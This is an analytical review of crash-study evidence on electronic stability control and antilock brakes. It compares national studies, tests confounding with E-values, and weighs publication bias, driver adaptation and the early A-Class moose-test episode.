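Thomas's *Comparative Accident Rates of Vehicles Equipped with Stability Control* found that in Britain, nearly 9,000 cars with ESC had only 3 percent fewer injury crashes than 41,318 similar cars without it. Thomas compared this with reductions of 22 percent in Sweden and 45 percent in Germany. But the British figure covers nearly every injury crash in which the car was moving, including those while turning or overtaking, whereas Page and Cuny describe the German figure, from Becker and colleagues, as a reduction in loss-of-control injury crashes. Comparing the two makes the British result look worse than it is. The British figure is better compared with the 7 and 8 percent reductions that Farmer and Dang found for police-reported crashes of all kinds.

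ESC also had less opportunity to prevent crashes in Britain, because two-thirds of them happened on dry roads, where the reduction was 2 percent. Only 2 percent happened on snow or ice, where the reduction was 25 percent. Crashes in which someone was killed or seriously injured fell by 19 percent overall and by 34 percent on wet roads. Thomas warned that the reduction in severe crashes may partly reflect better occupant protection in the newer cars. On dry roads, cars with ESC had 22 percent more fatal crashes, though the difference was not statistically significant.

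The German studies reported large effects, but several gave no confidence intervals. Unselt and colleagues compared DaimlerChrysler cars from before and after ESC became standard and found 40 percent fewer loss-of-control crashes and 16 percent fewer injury crashes overall. In 2005, Kreiss and colleagues estimated that ESC reduced the crashes it could affect by 32 percent and the fatal ones among them by 56 percent.

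In France, Page and Cuny studied 588 Renault Lagunas, 93 of which had ESC. After adjusting for the driver, the road and the age of the car, they estimated that ESC reduced relevant crashes by 43 percent, but the 95 percent interval ran from a 75 percent reduction to a 30 percent increase. This is weak evidence by itself, because it is consistent with no effect as well as with the other studies.

The Australasian study was much larger. Scully and Newstead identified 7,699 crashed vehicles with ESC, from 90 models, in five Australian states and New Zealand, and compared them with 203,186 vehicles without it. They used rear-end crashes as the control group. ESC reduced by 32 percent the number of single-vehicle crashes in which the driver was injured. The reduction was 27 percent for cars and 68 percent for four-wheel drives (roughly equivalent to American SUVs), close to Dang's first estimates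 of 35 and 67 percent. The effect on multi-vehicle crashes was unclear.

Scully and Newstead compared vehicles built in the same year, so their result, unlike the American ones, can't be due to the ESC vehicles being newer. But this design meant that the vehicles with ESC were often different models from those without it, and they may have had different kinds of owners.

### How the results compare

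| Study | Control crashes or measure of exposure | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Aga and Okada (2003), Japan | Vehicles in use | Single-vehicle: 36%; head-on: 28% |
| Lie and colleagues (2004), Sweden | Rear-end crashes on dry roads | All other injury crashes: 22%; wet roads: 32%; ice and snow: 38% |
| Dang (2004), US | Multi-vehicle crashes | Single-vehicle: cars 35%, SUVs 67%; fatal: 30% and 63% |
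| Farmer (2004), US | Registered vehicles | Single-vehicle: 41%; fatal single-vehicle: 56%; all fatal: 34% |
| Farmer (2006), US | Registered vehicles | Single-vehicle: cars 33%, SUVs 49%; fatal: 53% and 59% |
| Green and Woodrooffe (2006), US | Multi-vehicle crashes (for fatal crashes) | Fatal single-vehicle: cars 31%, SUVs 50% |
| Dang (2007), US | Crashes unrelated to skidding | Fatal run-off-road: cars 36%, LTVs 70%; all fatal: 14% and 28% |
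| Page and Cuny, France | Crashes unrelated to skidding or braking | Relevant injury crashes: 43% (not significant) |
| Thomas, Great Britain | Crashes of nearly stationary cars | Injury crashes: 3%; fatal or serious: 19% |
| Scully and Newstead (2007), Australia and New Zealand | Rear-end crashes | Single-vehicle with injured driver: cars 27%, four-wheel drives 68% |

Ferguson reviewed these studies in *The effectiveness of electronic stability control in reducing real-world crashes* (2007). She estimated that electronic stability control reduced fatal single-vehicle crashes by about 30 to 50 percent for cars and 50 to 70 percent for SUVs, and fatal rollovers by 70 to 90 percent for both. She found little or no effect on multi-vehicle crashes overall, but a 17 to 38 percent reduction in fatal ones.

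These ranges show how far the published estimates differed. They are not confidence intervals, and some results fall outside them, such as the 40 percent that Green and Woodrooffe found for fatal rollovers of cars. The American estimates are not fully independent. Dang, Farmer, and Green and Woodrooffe all studied fatal crashes from overlapping years, when only a limited set of models had ESC, so they partly counted the same crashes. The two outside experts who reviewed Dang's 2007 report for NHTSA were Farmer and Claes Tingvall, one of the Swedish researchers. The Swedish and Australasian results add more independent evidence because they come from crashes in other countries.

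## Could something other than stability control explain the fall in crashes?

Carmakers chose which models had ESC and buyers chose which models to drive, so the cars with ESC also differed from the others in ways that might have produced the reductions. But most of the studies compared run-off-road or single-vehicle crashes with control crashes, so a confounder could explain their results only if it reduced the first kind and left the second roughly unchanged. To explain Dang's results on fatal run-off-road crashes, it would have to reduce them by 36 percent for cars and 70 percent for LTVs.

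### Differences between the cars

The early samples consisted mostly of expensive cars. Mercedes-Benz and BMW made 61 percent of the cars in Dang's 2004 sample, and luxury models from General Motors made up another 23 percent. That is a good reason to doubt whether the results apply to cheap cars, but it can't explain the reductions in crashes, because Dang compared cars with others of the same make.

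Dang's 2007 report also contains a rough check on whether the effect was limited to German makes. All the General Motors cars except the Corvette had two-channel ESC, so her results for two-channel systems are in effect results for General Motors. In six states, these cars had 437 run-off-road crashes and 3,304 control crashes without ESC, and 145 and 1,638 with it. Run-off-road crashes therefore fell by 33 percent relative to control crashes, compared with 48 percent for the other cars. But most of the General Motors models were also large or expensive sedans. Dang acknowledged that her sample still overrepresented luxury vehicles, and she relied on European studies to predict that ESC would work across the whole fleet.

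In any given year, the cars with ESC were also newer on average than those without it, and an older car may have worn tyres or a younger second owner. But the Michigan reductions remained significant for vehicles no more than three years old, and vehicle age had no significant effect in Dang's small regression samples, even with ESC as the only other variable. Scully and Newstead compared vehicles built in the same year and, according to af Wåhlberg and Dorn, still found 28 percent fewer single-vehicle crashes with ESC, compared with 41 percent in Farmer's first estimate. Age may therefore explain part of the effect, but probably not most of it.

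Redesigns are harder to rule out. Dang could compare otherwise identical versions with and without ESC for only 11 car models. For many others, including the BMW 3 and 5 series and most Mercedes cars, the two versions belonged to different generations or were different variants. But most of her LTV models had no redesign in the year when ESC became standard or in the years on either side, and LTVs showed larger reductions than cars. If redesigns were the main cause, we would expect larger reductions in cars.

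Even so, a single model could have distorted the LTV result. Farmer, who reviewed the draft for NHTSA, recommended leaving out the redesigned Toyota 4Runner, which was harder to tip over, and Dang did so. Some doubtful comparisons remained. For example, three Infiniti models with ESC had no earlier versions, so she compared them with a different SUV, the QX4.

A redesign can also improve occupant protection, which may look like an effect of ESC in fatal crash data. A run-off-road crash is usually in FARS because someone in that vehicle died, but a control crash may be there because someone in the other vehicle died. Better protection would therefore remove more run-off-road crashes than control crashes from the fatal records. It would not remove them from police records, which also include crashes that everyone survives. In the police-reported data, run-off-road crashes fell by 45 percent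 for cars and 72 percent for LTVs, at least as much as in the fatal data, so occupant protection can't be the main explanation.

### Differences between the drivers

Careful drivers may be more likely to choose ESC, in which case ESC would get credit for crashes that their caution prevented. Comparing the same model before and after ESC became standard weakens this explanation, because both groups of owners chose that model, only a year or so apart. But af Wåhlberg and Dorn point out that this comparison does not control for every reason people had for buying. Some people may have chosen the later version because it had ESC.

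A meta-analysis tested in two ways whether cars with ESC crashed less because careful drivers had bought it first. If so, the estimated effects should have shrunk as ESC spread to other drivers. The effects shrank by only about 0.45 percentage points a year, which the meta-analysis described as very weak support for the hypothesis. It also compared studies that matched the same or similar models with studies that compared all cars with ESC to all cars without it. Drivers should differ more in the second kind of study, which should make the estimated effects larger, but they were about 14 percentage points smaller. This is evidence against differences between drivers as the main explanation, although the studies differed in other ways too.

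Other evidence suggests that selection does matter. Høye's (2011) meta-analysis of 12 studies, *The effects of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) on crashes*, concluded that drivers of cars with ESC were probably safer than other drivers. The Danish study *Effectiveness of electronic stability control on single-vehicle accidents* estimated a 31 percent reduction in single-vehicle injury crashes after adjusting for the driver, the car and the surroundings. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn list a 60 percent reduction for the same study, apparently the figure before adjustment. If so, differences that the police had recorded accounted for about half of the apparent benefit. The Danish researchers concluded that such studies should adjust at least for the driver's age and sex.

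Adjusting for the recorded differences raised Dang's estimate for cars from 36 to 54 percent, so those differences had made ESC look less effective. The Danish researchers compared different car models, whose drivers probably differed more than those in Dang's data.

### How strong would a hidden difference have to be?

Police record a driver's age and sex but not how cautious the driver is. Epidemiologists have a measure, the E-value, of how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain a result completely. Suppose that careless drivers are a times as common among people without ESC as among people with it, and that carelessness multiplies the risk of a run-off-road crash, relative to a control crash, by b. If ESC did nothing, carelessness could still make it look effective, but only by a factor of at most

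B = a × b / (a + b − 1)

The E-value is the number that a and b would both have to reach for B to equal the observed effect. With R as the observed effect, written as a number above 1 (for a reduction, 1 divided by the odds ratio), the solution is

E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

For fatal run-off-road crashes of cars, the odds ratio in Dang's data is 0.644, so R is 1.55 and E is 1.55 + √(1.55 × 0.55), or about 2.5. The table gives the same calculation for her other main results. The last column uses the end of the 95 percent interval closest to no effect.

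| Fatal crashes | Odds ratio | E-value | E-value for the weakest effect in the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-off-road, cars | 0.64 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Run-off-road, LTVs | 0.30 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| First-event rollover, cars | 0.30 | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| First-event rollover, LTVs | 0.12 | 15.9 | 7.1 |

These are minimum values. Two ratios of 2.5 are enough to explain the reduction only if every driver without ESC is careless and 40 percent of those with it are. If the shares are instead 40 percent and 16 percent, the ratio between them is still 2.5. But if careless drivers have 2.5 times the risk, the apparent reduction is then only 22.5 percent. Carelessness that raises the risk of every kind of crash equally explains none of the reduction, because it cancels out in the odds ratio.

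The Danish figures give an idea of how large the bias can be in practice. If the adjustment raised the odds ratio from 0.40 to 0.69, the recorded confounders had exaggerated the effect by a factor of about 1.7. That is more than the 1.55 needed to explain away Dang's result for run-off-road crashes of cars, but far less than the 3.3 needed for LTVs. A bias that large is less likely in Dang's data, because she compared successive versions of the same or similar models, but the result for cars is not strong enough to rule it out. Explaining away the result for LTVs would require a difference between drivers for which there is no evidence.

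The E-value does not show whether a hidden confounder exists. It doesn't account for errors in the records, a badly chosen control group or unpublished studies. Several weak confounders can also jointly explain an effect that none could explain alone. The E-value is the wrong measure for a change that always came with ESC. If every car with ESC was also redesigned and no car without it was, a is infinite and B equals b. To explain the whole effect, the redesign would then only need to cut fatal run-off-road crashes by 36 percent for cars, or 70 percent for LTVs.

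### Drivers who take more risks

Selection would make ESC look more effective than it is, whereas behavioural adaptation would make it less effective, because drivers who feel protected would take more risks. Adaptation is a serious possibility, since drivers seem to have reacted to antilock brakes this way. The results already include any extra run-off-road crashes it causes, so it inflates the estimates only if it also adds crashes in the control group.

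Af Wåhlberg and Dorn cite Rudin-Brown and colleagues (2009) and Vadeby and colleagues (2011) to support the idea that drivers with ESC might become more careless and cause other types of crashes. Høye thought some drivers may adapt, but probably not enough to offset the benefit, and suggested that adaptation may be limited because people know little about ESC. That is only partly reassuring, because people could learn more about it.

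Early data from Australia and New Zealand hinted that drivers were adapting to ESC. In the unadjusted figures that af Wåhlberg and Dorn took from Scully and Newstead's 2007 study, vehicles with ESC had 12 percent more multi-vehicle crashes than expected from their rear-end crashes and 5 percent more police-reported crashes overall, but 11 percent fewer crashes that injured the driver. Slightly riskier driving in cars that rarely skid might explain why there were more minor crashes and fewer serious ones. But by 2010 Scully and Newstead had data on about three times as many crashed vehicles with ESC. The 12 percent increase had shrunk to 3 percent, and police-reported crashes overall were 3 percent less frequent than expected.

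Farmer's results are better evidence because his crash rates per registered vehicle include the effect of any new risks. The rates were still 7 percent lower overall with ESC, and 34 percent lower for fatal crashes. A Finnish study by Koisaari and colleagues (2019), which af Wåhlberg and Dorn include in their meta-analysis, used actual distances driven. Cars with ESC had 49 percent fewer at-fault injury crashes per kilometre, a larger reduction than most studies with control crashes have found. But Koisaari and colleagues did not match car models, so safer drivers may account for part of the reduction.

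These results make it unlikely that drivers' adaptation to ESC cancelled its benefit in the first years, but they can't rule out slower changes in habits. According to af Wåhlberg and Dorn, none of the studies accounted for how long each driver had been driving with ESC.

### Studies that nobody published

If researchers are less likely to publish studies that find no effect, the average of the published studies will be too high. In a 2008 meta-analysis that Høye later updated, Erke pooled the available studies and estimated that ESC reduced single-vehicle crashes by 49 percent, with an interval from 42 to 55 percent. A sensitivity analysis indicated that publication bias had probably affected this estimate, which was also larger than one would expect from studies of how many crashes ESC could influence. Erke concluded that the true effect was probably somewhat smaller than most studies suggested.

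Høye estimated that stability control reduced single-vehicle crashes by only 25 percent, run-off-road crashes by 40 percent, rollovers by 50 percent, and all crashes involving a loss of control by about 40 percent. She considered even these figures somewhat too high, especially for non-fatal crashes. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn criticise her for including both Farmer's and Dang's studies, which partly counted the same crashes, and for attributing 18 estimates to a paper in which they found none.

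One meta-analysis used Egger's test, which checks whether small studies report larger effects than big ones. That pattern can be a sign of publication bias, because small studies with disappointing results are the easiest to leave unpublished. The test detected it for two of seven types of outcome, injury crashes as a whole and run-off-road crashes. It did not detect it for fatal single-vehicle crashes, where the pooled reduction was about 45 percent, with an interval from 36 to 52 percent.

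The result for run-off-road crashes probably has a different explanation. All 14 samples in that test came from Dang's 2007 report, which covered cars and LTVs in seven states. She published the 14 results together, so the test can't have detected missing studies among them. ESC works better in LTVs, and the LTV sample was smaller than the car sample in every state, which is enough to make small samples show larger effects.

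Publication bias probably inflated the early averages. But it is not a plausible explanation for the strong result of a large study such as Dang's, which also reports findings that do not favour ESC.

### Results that do not fit

The most awkward of those findings is the statistically non-significant 36 percent rise in fatal crashes between cars and pedestrians, cyclists or animals. The cars with ESC had 69 such crashes, when about 51 were expected. Høye also found an increase, but her data included Dang's, so her result is not independent confirmation.

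Occupant protection may have contributed here too. It saves people inside the car, and so reduces fatal control crashes, but doesn't protect pedestrians. The ratio of pedestrian crashes to control crashes would then rise even if no more pedestrians died. This would fit the police-reported data, in which pedestrian crashes fell by 26 percent for cars. More careless driving is another possible cause, but police-reported pedestrian crashes would then probably have risen as well.

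NHTSA's acceptance of one-sided tests, which lowered the chi-square value needed for significance from 3.84 to 2.71, is a smaller problem. The main results are well above both thresholds, with values from 8.6 for fatal run-off-road crashes of cars to 37.6 for fatal rollovers of LTVs. But the 34 percent reduction in fatal collisions in which the LTV was at fault has a value of 3.64, so it is significant only on a one-sided test.

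A one-sided test also assumes in advance that a device can't make things worse, so it can count a reduction in crashes as significant but not an equally strong increase. In Dang's data, LTVs had 6 fatal crashes of miscellaneous single-vehicle types without ESC and 9 with it, an apparent increase of 142 percent. The chi-square value was 2.78, which would have counted as significant for a reduction. This is very weak evidence of harm, because there were so few crashes and the category includes fires, falling objects and collisions with parked cars.

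One American analysis of fatal crashes contradicts part of the usual account. After controlling for driver, vehicle and environmental factors, it found that ESC was highly effective against first-event rollovers, less effective against other rollovers, and not effective against fatal crashes without a rollover. Dang's counts suggest how this could happen. Among the fatal crashes in her data other than first-event rollovers and control-group crashes, the estimated reduction is 14 percent for cars (95 percent interval from a 9 percent increase to a 33 percent reduction) and 21 percent for LTVs (from an 8 percent increase to a 43 percent reduction). Neither reduction is statistically significant, because this broad category includes many collisions that ESC can't prevent.

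Among run-off-road crashes that did not begin with a rollover, the reductions are 29 percent for cars (4 to 47) and 47 percent for LTVs (13 to 68). A much larger analysis for NHTSA by Kahane (2014), as tabulated by af Wåhlberg and Dorn, found similar reductions in fatal single-vehicle crashes without a rollover, at 31 percent for cars and 46 percent for LTVs. The dissenting analysis therefore most likely differs because it used too broad a category or too few crashes, though different adjustments may also have contributed.

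*The effects of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) on fatal crash rates* (af Wåhlberg and Dorn, 2023) poses a more fundamental challenge. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn tested whether American fatal crash rates from 1991 to 2021 had fallen as much as the published estimates implied, rather than comparing cars with and without ESC. They detected no effect on single-vehicle crashes and an effect on rollovers at most two-thirds as large as earlier estimates. The relevant crashes had mostly been declining before ESC arrived, and declined more slowly afterwards. They attribute the discrepancy with earlier estimates to induced exposure and self-selected samples.

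The study covers everyone, so it avoids the problem of who buys which car. But it can't easily separate ESC from everything else that changed on American roads in 30 years, and it found that other factors, such as the number of vehicles per person, could explain the trends. The expected effect was also small for a long time. By the study's figures, about 17 percent of American vehicles had ESC in 2010, so even a 40 percent reduction in fatal single-vehicle crashes would have lowered the national total by only about 7 percent. Low adoption becomes a weaker explanation towards 2021, when many more vehicles had ESC. The study is a reason to distrust the highest estimates, but it isn't strong enough to outweigh the direct comparisons.

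### Why the pattern across crash types matters

The rival explanations are less convincing when we consider several results together. If crashes fell because vehicles with stability control had more careful drivers, at-fault collisions with other vehicles should have fallen about as much as run-off-road crashes, since careful drivers should cause fewer collisions of every kind. In Dang's police-reported data for cars, at-fault collisions with other vehicles fell by 13 percent and run-off-road crashes by 45 percent. For LTVs, the figures were 16 and 72 percent. *The effectiveness of electronic stability control in reducing real-world crashes* describes a similar contrast in studies from several countries.

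Af Wåhlberg and Dorn object that researchers can get impressive percentages by defining the relevant crashes narrowly. They found that rollover reductions tended to be larger where rollovers made up a smaller share of the sample. The objection is fair in that an 88 percent reduction in rollovers is not an 88 percent reduction in danger. But a device that corrects skids should have a larger percentage effect on a category where more of the crashes involve skids, so a larger effect in a narrower category is not in itself a sign of bias.

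Some other explanations also fit this pattern. A careful driver who slows down for wet bends would have fewer skids in particular, and new tyres also help most on slippery roads. Høye suggested that the larger effect in SUVs might be due to differences between SUV drivers and car drivers. More specific results help to separate these explanations from the effect of ESC. For example, Aga and Okada found that ESC had little effect on crashes in which the driver had failed to notice something. Careful drivers should have fewer of those crashes too. The study is weak evidence by itself, but its result is predicted if ESC reduces crashes and does not follow if ESC owners are simply better drivers.

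## Why did antilock brakes, which did well on test tracks, not bring the same result?

Antilock brakes (ABS) did well on test tracks, and from 1994 on, more than half of new American cars had them, but their net effect on fatal crashes was close to zero. Carmakers first made ABS standard on large and expensive cars, as they later did with ESC, and researchers evaluated the two devices with much the same methods. If careful owners or newer cars were enough to make a device look effective in crash records, ABS should have looked effective too.

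### What the tests promised

In an emergency, many drivers brake too hard and lock the wheels. If the front wheels lock, the car slides straight ahead no matter how the driver steers, and if the rear wheels lock, it can spin. Four-wheel ABS keeps all the wheels turning, so the driver can brake hard and steer at the same time.

Between 1988 and 1991, NHTSA tested 14 vehicles with four-wheel ABS at its track in Ohio, with the system switched on and off. The agency's later evaluation, *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009), reports the results. With ABS on, no vehicle turned sideways at all in 494 straight-line panic stops. With ABS off, vehicles turned in 72 of 88 stops on wet Jennite, a slippery road sealant, and in 11 of those they turned by more than 45 degrees. With ABS on, every vehicle also successfully completed panic stops in a bend or during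 a lane change on wet surfaces.

The effect of ABS on stopping distance depended on the surface. It shortened the typical stop by 5 percent on dry concrete, 14 percent on ordinary wet pavement and 43 percent on wet Jennite. On gravel it lengthened the stop by 28 percent, because locked wheels pile up gravel in front of them, which slows the car.

These results raised high hopes. *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, by the General Motors researcher Evans, cites a German study of past crashes that predicted ABS on every car could cut severe crashes by 10 to 15 percent. In 1991, the US Congress told NHTSA to consider new brake standards for light vehicles, including ABS. But the drivers in the track tests were experts who knew they would have to brake hard and steer gently, and none of the tests began with a car already sliding.

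### The first crash studies

In January 1994, the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurance research body, compared collision claims for 1992 models with standard ABS to claims for the 1991 versions without it, and found little or no difference. This was weak evidence against ABS, because many of the claims came from low-speed collisions that ABS could hardly affect, and a benefit in one type of crash could have offset harm in another.

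Kahane (1994), in *Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Antilock Brake Systems for Passenger Cars*, separated fatal crashes from 1989 to 1993 by type. He compared cars from the last two model years without ABS with cars from the first two that had it. His control group was multi-vehicle crashes on dry roads, where ABS seemed to make little difference.

| Fatal crashes | Cars without ABS | Cars with ABS |
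|---|---|---|
| Multi-vehicle, dry roads (control) | 1,021 | 858 |
| Multi-vehicle, wet roads | 246 | 158 |
| Run-off-road | 431 | 463 |

If ABS had no effect, the cars with it would have had about 207 multi-vehicle crashes on wet roads and 362 run-off-road crashes. They had 24 percent fewer of these multi-vehicle crashes than expected, but 28 percent more run-off-road crashes. Fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists, animals and trains fell by 27 percent, but the extra run-off-road crashes nearly cancelled the gains.

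Other researchers found the same pattern. A Swedish study had already reported a shift from collisions with other vehicles to running off the road. IIHS also found 28 percent more run-off-road crashes when it studied later fatal crashes, from 1993 to 1995. Using police reports from five states, Evans found that ABS was associated with a 10 percent lower relative risk of crashing on wet roads and a 39 percent higher relative risk of rolling over (with standard errors of 3 and 16 points). In July 1996, NHTSA indefinitely deferred any ABS requirement for light vehicles.

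Three follow-up studies between 2000 and 2002 found smaller increases in run-off-road crashes, or none, and the increases for cars were no longer statistically significant. Safety researchers and officials largely concluded that the problem had gone away. Kahane and Dang point out that these studies covered only two or three years of crashes, so a real increase could easily have failed to reach significance. Many models also got air bags at about the same time as ABS, and the earlier analyses had counted deaths prevented by the air bags as a benefit of ABS.

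### The long-term evaluation

For the 2009 evaluation, Kahane and Dang had data on 38,251 cars in fatal crashes from 1995 to 2007, about ten times as many as the 1994 study. They compared 60 models over the two years before and after a large change in the share of cars with ABS. Their control group was nearly the same as the one in Dang's ESC report. To correct for air bags, they gave extra weight to crashes that air bags had made less common in the records. For example, a frontal crash that killed only a belted driver whose air bag reduces the risk of death by 25 percent counted as 1/(1 − 0.25), or 1.33 crashes.

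After this correction, the group in which 7 percent of cars had ABS had 5,467 control crashes and 4,784 run-off-road crashes. The group in which 88 percent had ABS had 5,808 control crashes and 5,435 run-off-road crashes. If run-off-road crashes had risen in proportion to control crashes, the second group would have had about 5,082, so the actual count was 7 percent higher than expected. The estimated increase for a change from no ABS to ABS on every car was 9 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 3 to 15 percent.

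The table compares the estimated percentage reductions for passenger cars with those Dang found for ESC. As before, a minus sign means an increase and an asterisk means the result is not statistically significant.

| Type of crash | ABS, fatal | ESC, fatal | ABS, police-reported | ESC, police-reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-off-road | −9 | 36 | −1* | 45 |
| At fault in a multi-vehicle crash | 4* | 19* | 17 | 13 |
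| All crashes | 1* | 14* | 6 | 8 |

For cars, the interval for all fatal crashes ran from a 2 percent increase to a 4 percent reduction, so a large benefit is unlikely. For LTVs, the estimate was a 1 percent increase. Fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and animals fell by 13 percent for cars and 14 percent for LTVs, but the extra run-off-road crashes again offset most of the gain.

ABS reduced crashes of all severities combined by 6 percent for cars and 8 percent for LTVs, almost as much as ESC, which reduced them by 8 percent and 10 percent. Injury crashes fell by about as much as crashes overall. The two devices differ mainly in their effect on fatal crashes, so an insurer who counted only claims might have rated them about equal.

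Even the small benefit in fatal crashes may be overstated. Evans estimated that on wet roads, cars with ABS were 32 percent less likely to run into the car ahead but 30 percent more likely to be hit from behind, perhaps because they stopped sooner than the driver behind expected. Kahane and Dang counted cars hit from behind as control crashes, so any such increase would make ABS look more effective than it is. Dang's ESC estimates don't have this problem, because the cars she compared all had ABS, whether or not they had ESC.

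### Why did more cars run off the road?

The increase was concentrated on wet, snowy or icy roads, where ABS is most likely to activate. Fatal run-off-road crashes of cars rose by 34 percent on those roads, compared with a non-significant 4 percent on dry roads. This makes it hard to attribute the increase to an unrelated change in the cars, such as more power or a sportier image. Kahane and Dang had also excluded the Camaro, the Firebird and the Mustang, whose drivers often run off the road. Several other models lost standard ABS after 2000, so their newer versions had less of it, and the versions with ABS still had more run-off-road crashes. For that group, however, Kahane and Dang had to measure exposure by registrations, because the cars with ABS had unexpectedly few control crashes.

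ABS lets a driver steer while braking hard, so one who panics and steers sharply may leave the road. With locked front wheels, the car would slide straight ahead. On a wet road, even moderate steering can be too much, because braking and cornering use the same grip. In the usual approximation, a tyre that uses 90 percent of its grip for braking has √(1 − 0.9²), or 44 percent, left for cornering. If the car then starts to rotate, ABS usually can't stop the rotation, but ESC can.

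Two results fit this explanation. First, the largest increase was in fatal crashes where the side of the car hit a fixed object (30 percent in all conditions and 85 percent on slippery roads), and a car that hits a tree sideways has probably been rotating. Second, fatal run-off-road crashes did not rise for pickups, vans and SUVs that had ABS only on the rear wheels (the estimate was a non-significant 4 percent reduction). Their front wheels could still lock, so drivers couldn't steer during panic braking. When manufacturers moved from rear-wheel to four-wheel ABS, fatal run-off-road crashes usually increased.

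Sharp or excessive steering best explains the crash data, but nobody has shown that it happened often enough to account for them. NHTSA looked for such steering in a driving simulator and among volunteers on real roads and found little evidence of it, so Kahane and Dang still regarded the cause as unknown.

Some drivers may have misused the brake pedal. ABS needs firm, steady pressure, but many drivers had learned to pump the brakes. It also makes the pedal vibrate, which can startle a driver into letting go. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2002) describes a 1998 telephone survey in which most drivers had heard of ABS, but many didn't know what it did or whether their car had it.

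In 1995, NHTSA, manufacturers and insurers began teaching drivers of cars with ABS to keep their foot on the brake. The estimated increase in fatal run-off-road crashes with ABS fell from 28 percent before then to 9 percent afterward. This suggests misuse was part of the problem, although the two estimates also differ in their models and control groups. Misuse is a poor explanation for the remaining increase, because drivers who release the brake should also hit more cars in front of them. Yet on slippery roads, cars with ABS had 37 percent fewer police-reported collisions in which their drivers were at fault.

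Drivers may have offset the benefit of antilock brakes by driving faster or paying less attention. Aschenbrenner and Biehl, in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, tested this idea with taxi drivers in Munich. They started from risk homeostasis theory, which holds that people accept a certain level of risk and drive less carefully when a device makes driving safer. The theory therefore predicts that antilock brakes will not reduce crashes in the long run.

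The researchers randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without ABS. This design is stronger than any of the American comparisons, because cautious drivers could not choose the taxis with ABS. They collected crash data from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. According to Evans, the two groups did not differ in overall crash rate but had different types of crashes. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

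The experiment is good evidence that better brakes don't necessarily reduce crashes, even when the drivers are comparable. It doesn't show that changes in driving cancelled the whole benefit. Evans notes that the crashes ABS seemed to cause were less severe than those it prevented, which suggests a net reduction in harm. Professional drivers who spend all day in city traffic may also adapt their driving more than ordinary motorists do, and they have less opportunity to run off a country road.

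Mazzae and colleagues lent ordinary drivers instrumented cars for two months, with ABS working in one month and not in the other. They found no significant difference in speed, acceleration, steering, following distance or lane changes. They did find differences between age groups, so the measurements were sensitive enough to detect some real differences in driving. Other researchers had found that people drove faster on a closed course after hearing about the benefits of ABS and practising with it. The evidence for riskier driving is mixed, and it does not explain why one type of crash rose while others fell.

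Harless and Hoffer proposed in 2002 that the increase occurred almost entirely among drivers who had been drinking. Kahane and Dang got a similar result at first, with 54 percent more run-off-road crashes among drinking drivers and 1 percent fewer among sober ones. But the 54 percent depended on a fall in the drinking drivers' control crashes from 272 to 205, while those of sober drivers rose from 4,058 to 4,456. Kahane and Dang attributed the fall to chance, which is doubtful because it is about four standard errors by the formula in the earlier worked example. Their other comparisons are more convincing because they don't depend on those small counts. On slippery roads, with the same control group for everyone, the increase was 26 percent for drinking drivers and 23 percent for sober ones.

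Longer stopping distances on gravel and soft verges may also have added some crashes. If they were the main cause, we would expect a large rise in cars running head-on into trees and poles, but the category made up mostly of those crashes rose by only 3 percent.

### What this means for the ESC results

Researchers at NHTSA and IIHS evaluated both ABS and ESC, and some of them worked on both. The NHTSA researchers used control crashes and the same formula for each device, and found more fatal run-off-road crashes with ABS and fewer with ESC. Charles Farmer's teams at IIHS compared successive versions of the same vehicle models and found the same difference. The methods therefore did not guarantee a favourable result, and both organisations published unfavourable ones.

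The contrast also weakens some rival explanations for the ESC results. The cars with ABS were mostly newer than those without it, and their buyers could have been more careful, yet these cars ran off the road more often. However, mass-market General Motors cars dominated the early ABS samples, while the early ESC samples leaned towards luxury cars, so something peculiar to luxury cars or their owners could have affected only the ESC results. We also can't tell from the ABS record whether the true reduction from ESC is 36 percent or 25 percent.

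Adoption rates would have wrongly suggested that ABS was the more effective device, since only 22 percent of new American cars had ESC in model year 2007, far fewer than had ABS. Tests could not show which was better either, because both devices worked as designed. More realistic tests help, but even NHTSA's simulator and road studies with ordinary drivers found little sign of the extra run-off-road crashes.

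ABS reached nearly every new vehicle anyway, because ESC needs its hardware and the US requires ESC. Kahane and Dang estimated that cars with both would have 30 percent fewer fatal run-off-road crashes than cars with neither (1.09 × 0.64 = 0.70). Kahane's summary of NHTSA's estimates, *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, lists an estimated 1,362 lives saved by ESC in 2012 but has no entry for ABS.

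## Did carmakers and buyers adopt stability control because of the evidence?

If carmakers and buyers adopted ESC because researchers had measured a large benefit, adoption should have been slow until 2003, when Aga and Okada published the first crash count, and faster afterwards. It should also have been fastest for SUVs, where the measured benefit was largest, and about the same in countries where people could read the same studies.

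### Before anyone had counted crashes

Mercedes-Benz and BMW had already made ESC standard on all their American models by 2003. According to Dang, both made it standard on some models in 1997, and Mercedes-Benz extended it to the rest by 2000 and BMW by 2001. They knew how the system behaved on a test track and had good reasons to expect it to prevent skids, but carmakers had known as much about antilock brakes.

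Mercedes also had a more pressing reason. On 21 October 1997, soon after the launch of the A-Class, its first compact car, the Swedish magazine *Teknikens Värld* rolled one over in a "moose test", in which the driver swerves out of a lane and back without braking, as if to avoid an animal. According to Automotive News Europe's *Autos must pass many moose tests* (1997), the magazine started at 60 km/h and raised the speed in steps until the car reached its limit, usually at 70 to 75 km/h. The A-Class rolled at 60 km/h. Mercedes' drivers had covered 3 million test miles in 500 cars, but The Independent's *The first faltering steps of the Baby Benz* reported that none of them had done this test. About 1,400 journalists had also driven the car, apparently without criticising its stability.

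Other testers got mixed results. Automotive News Europe listed 17 tests up to 5 November. One was marked as using a car with ESC, and that car passed. In the other 16, the A-Class passed nine times, went up on two wheels four times and rolled over three times, once in a test by Mercedes itself. The courses and tyres differed. Nobody could tell from these results how dangerous the A-Class was on real roads, let alone how many crashes ESC would prevent.

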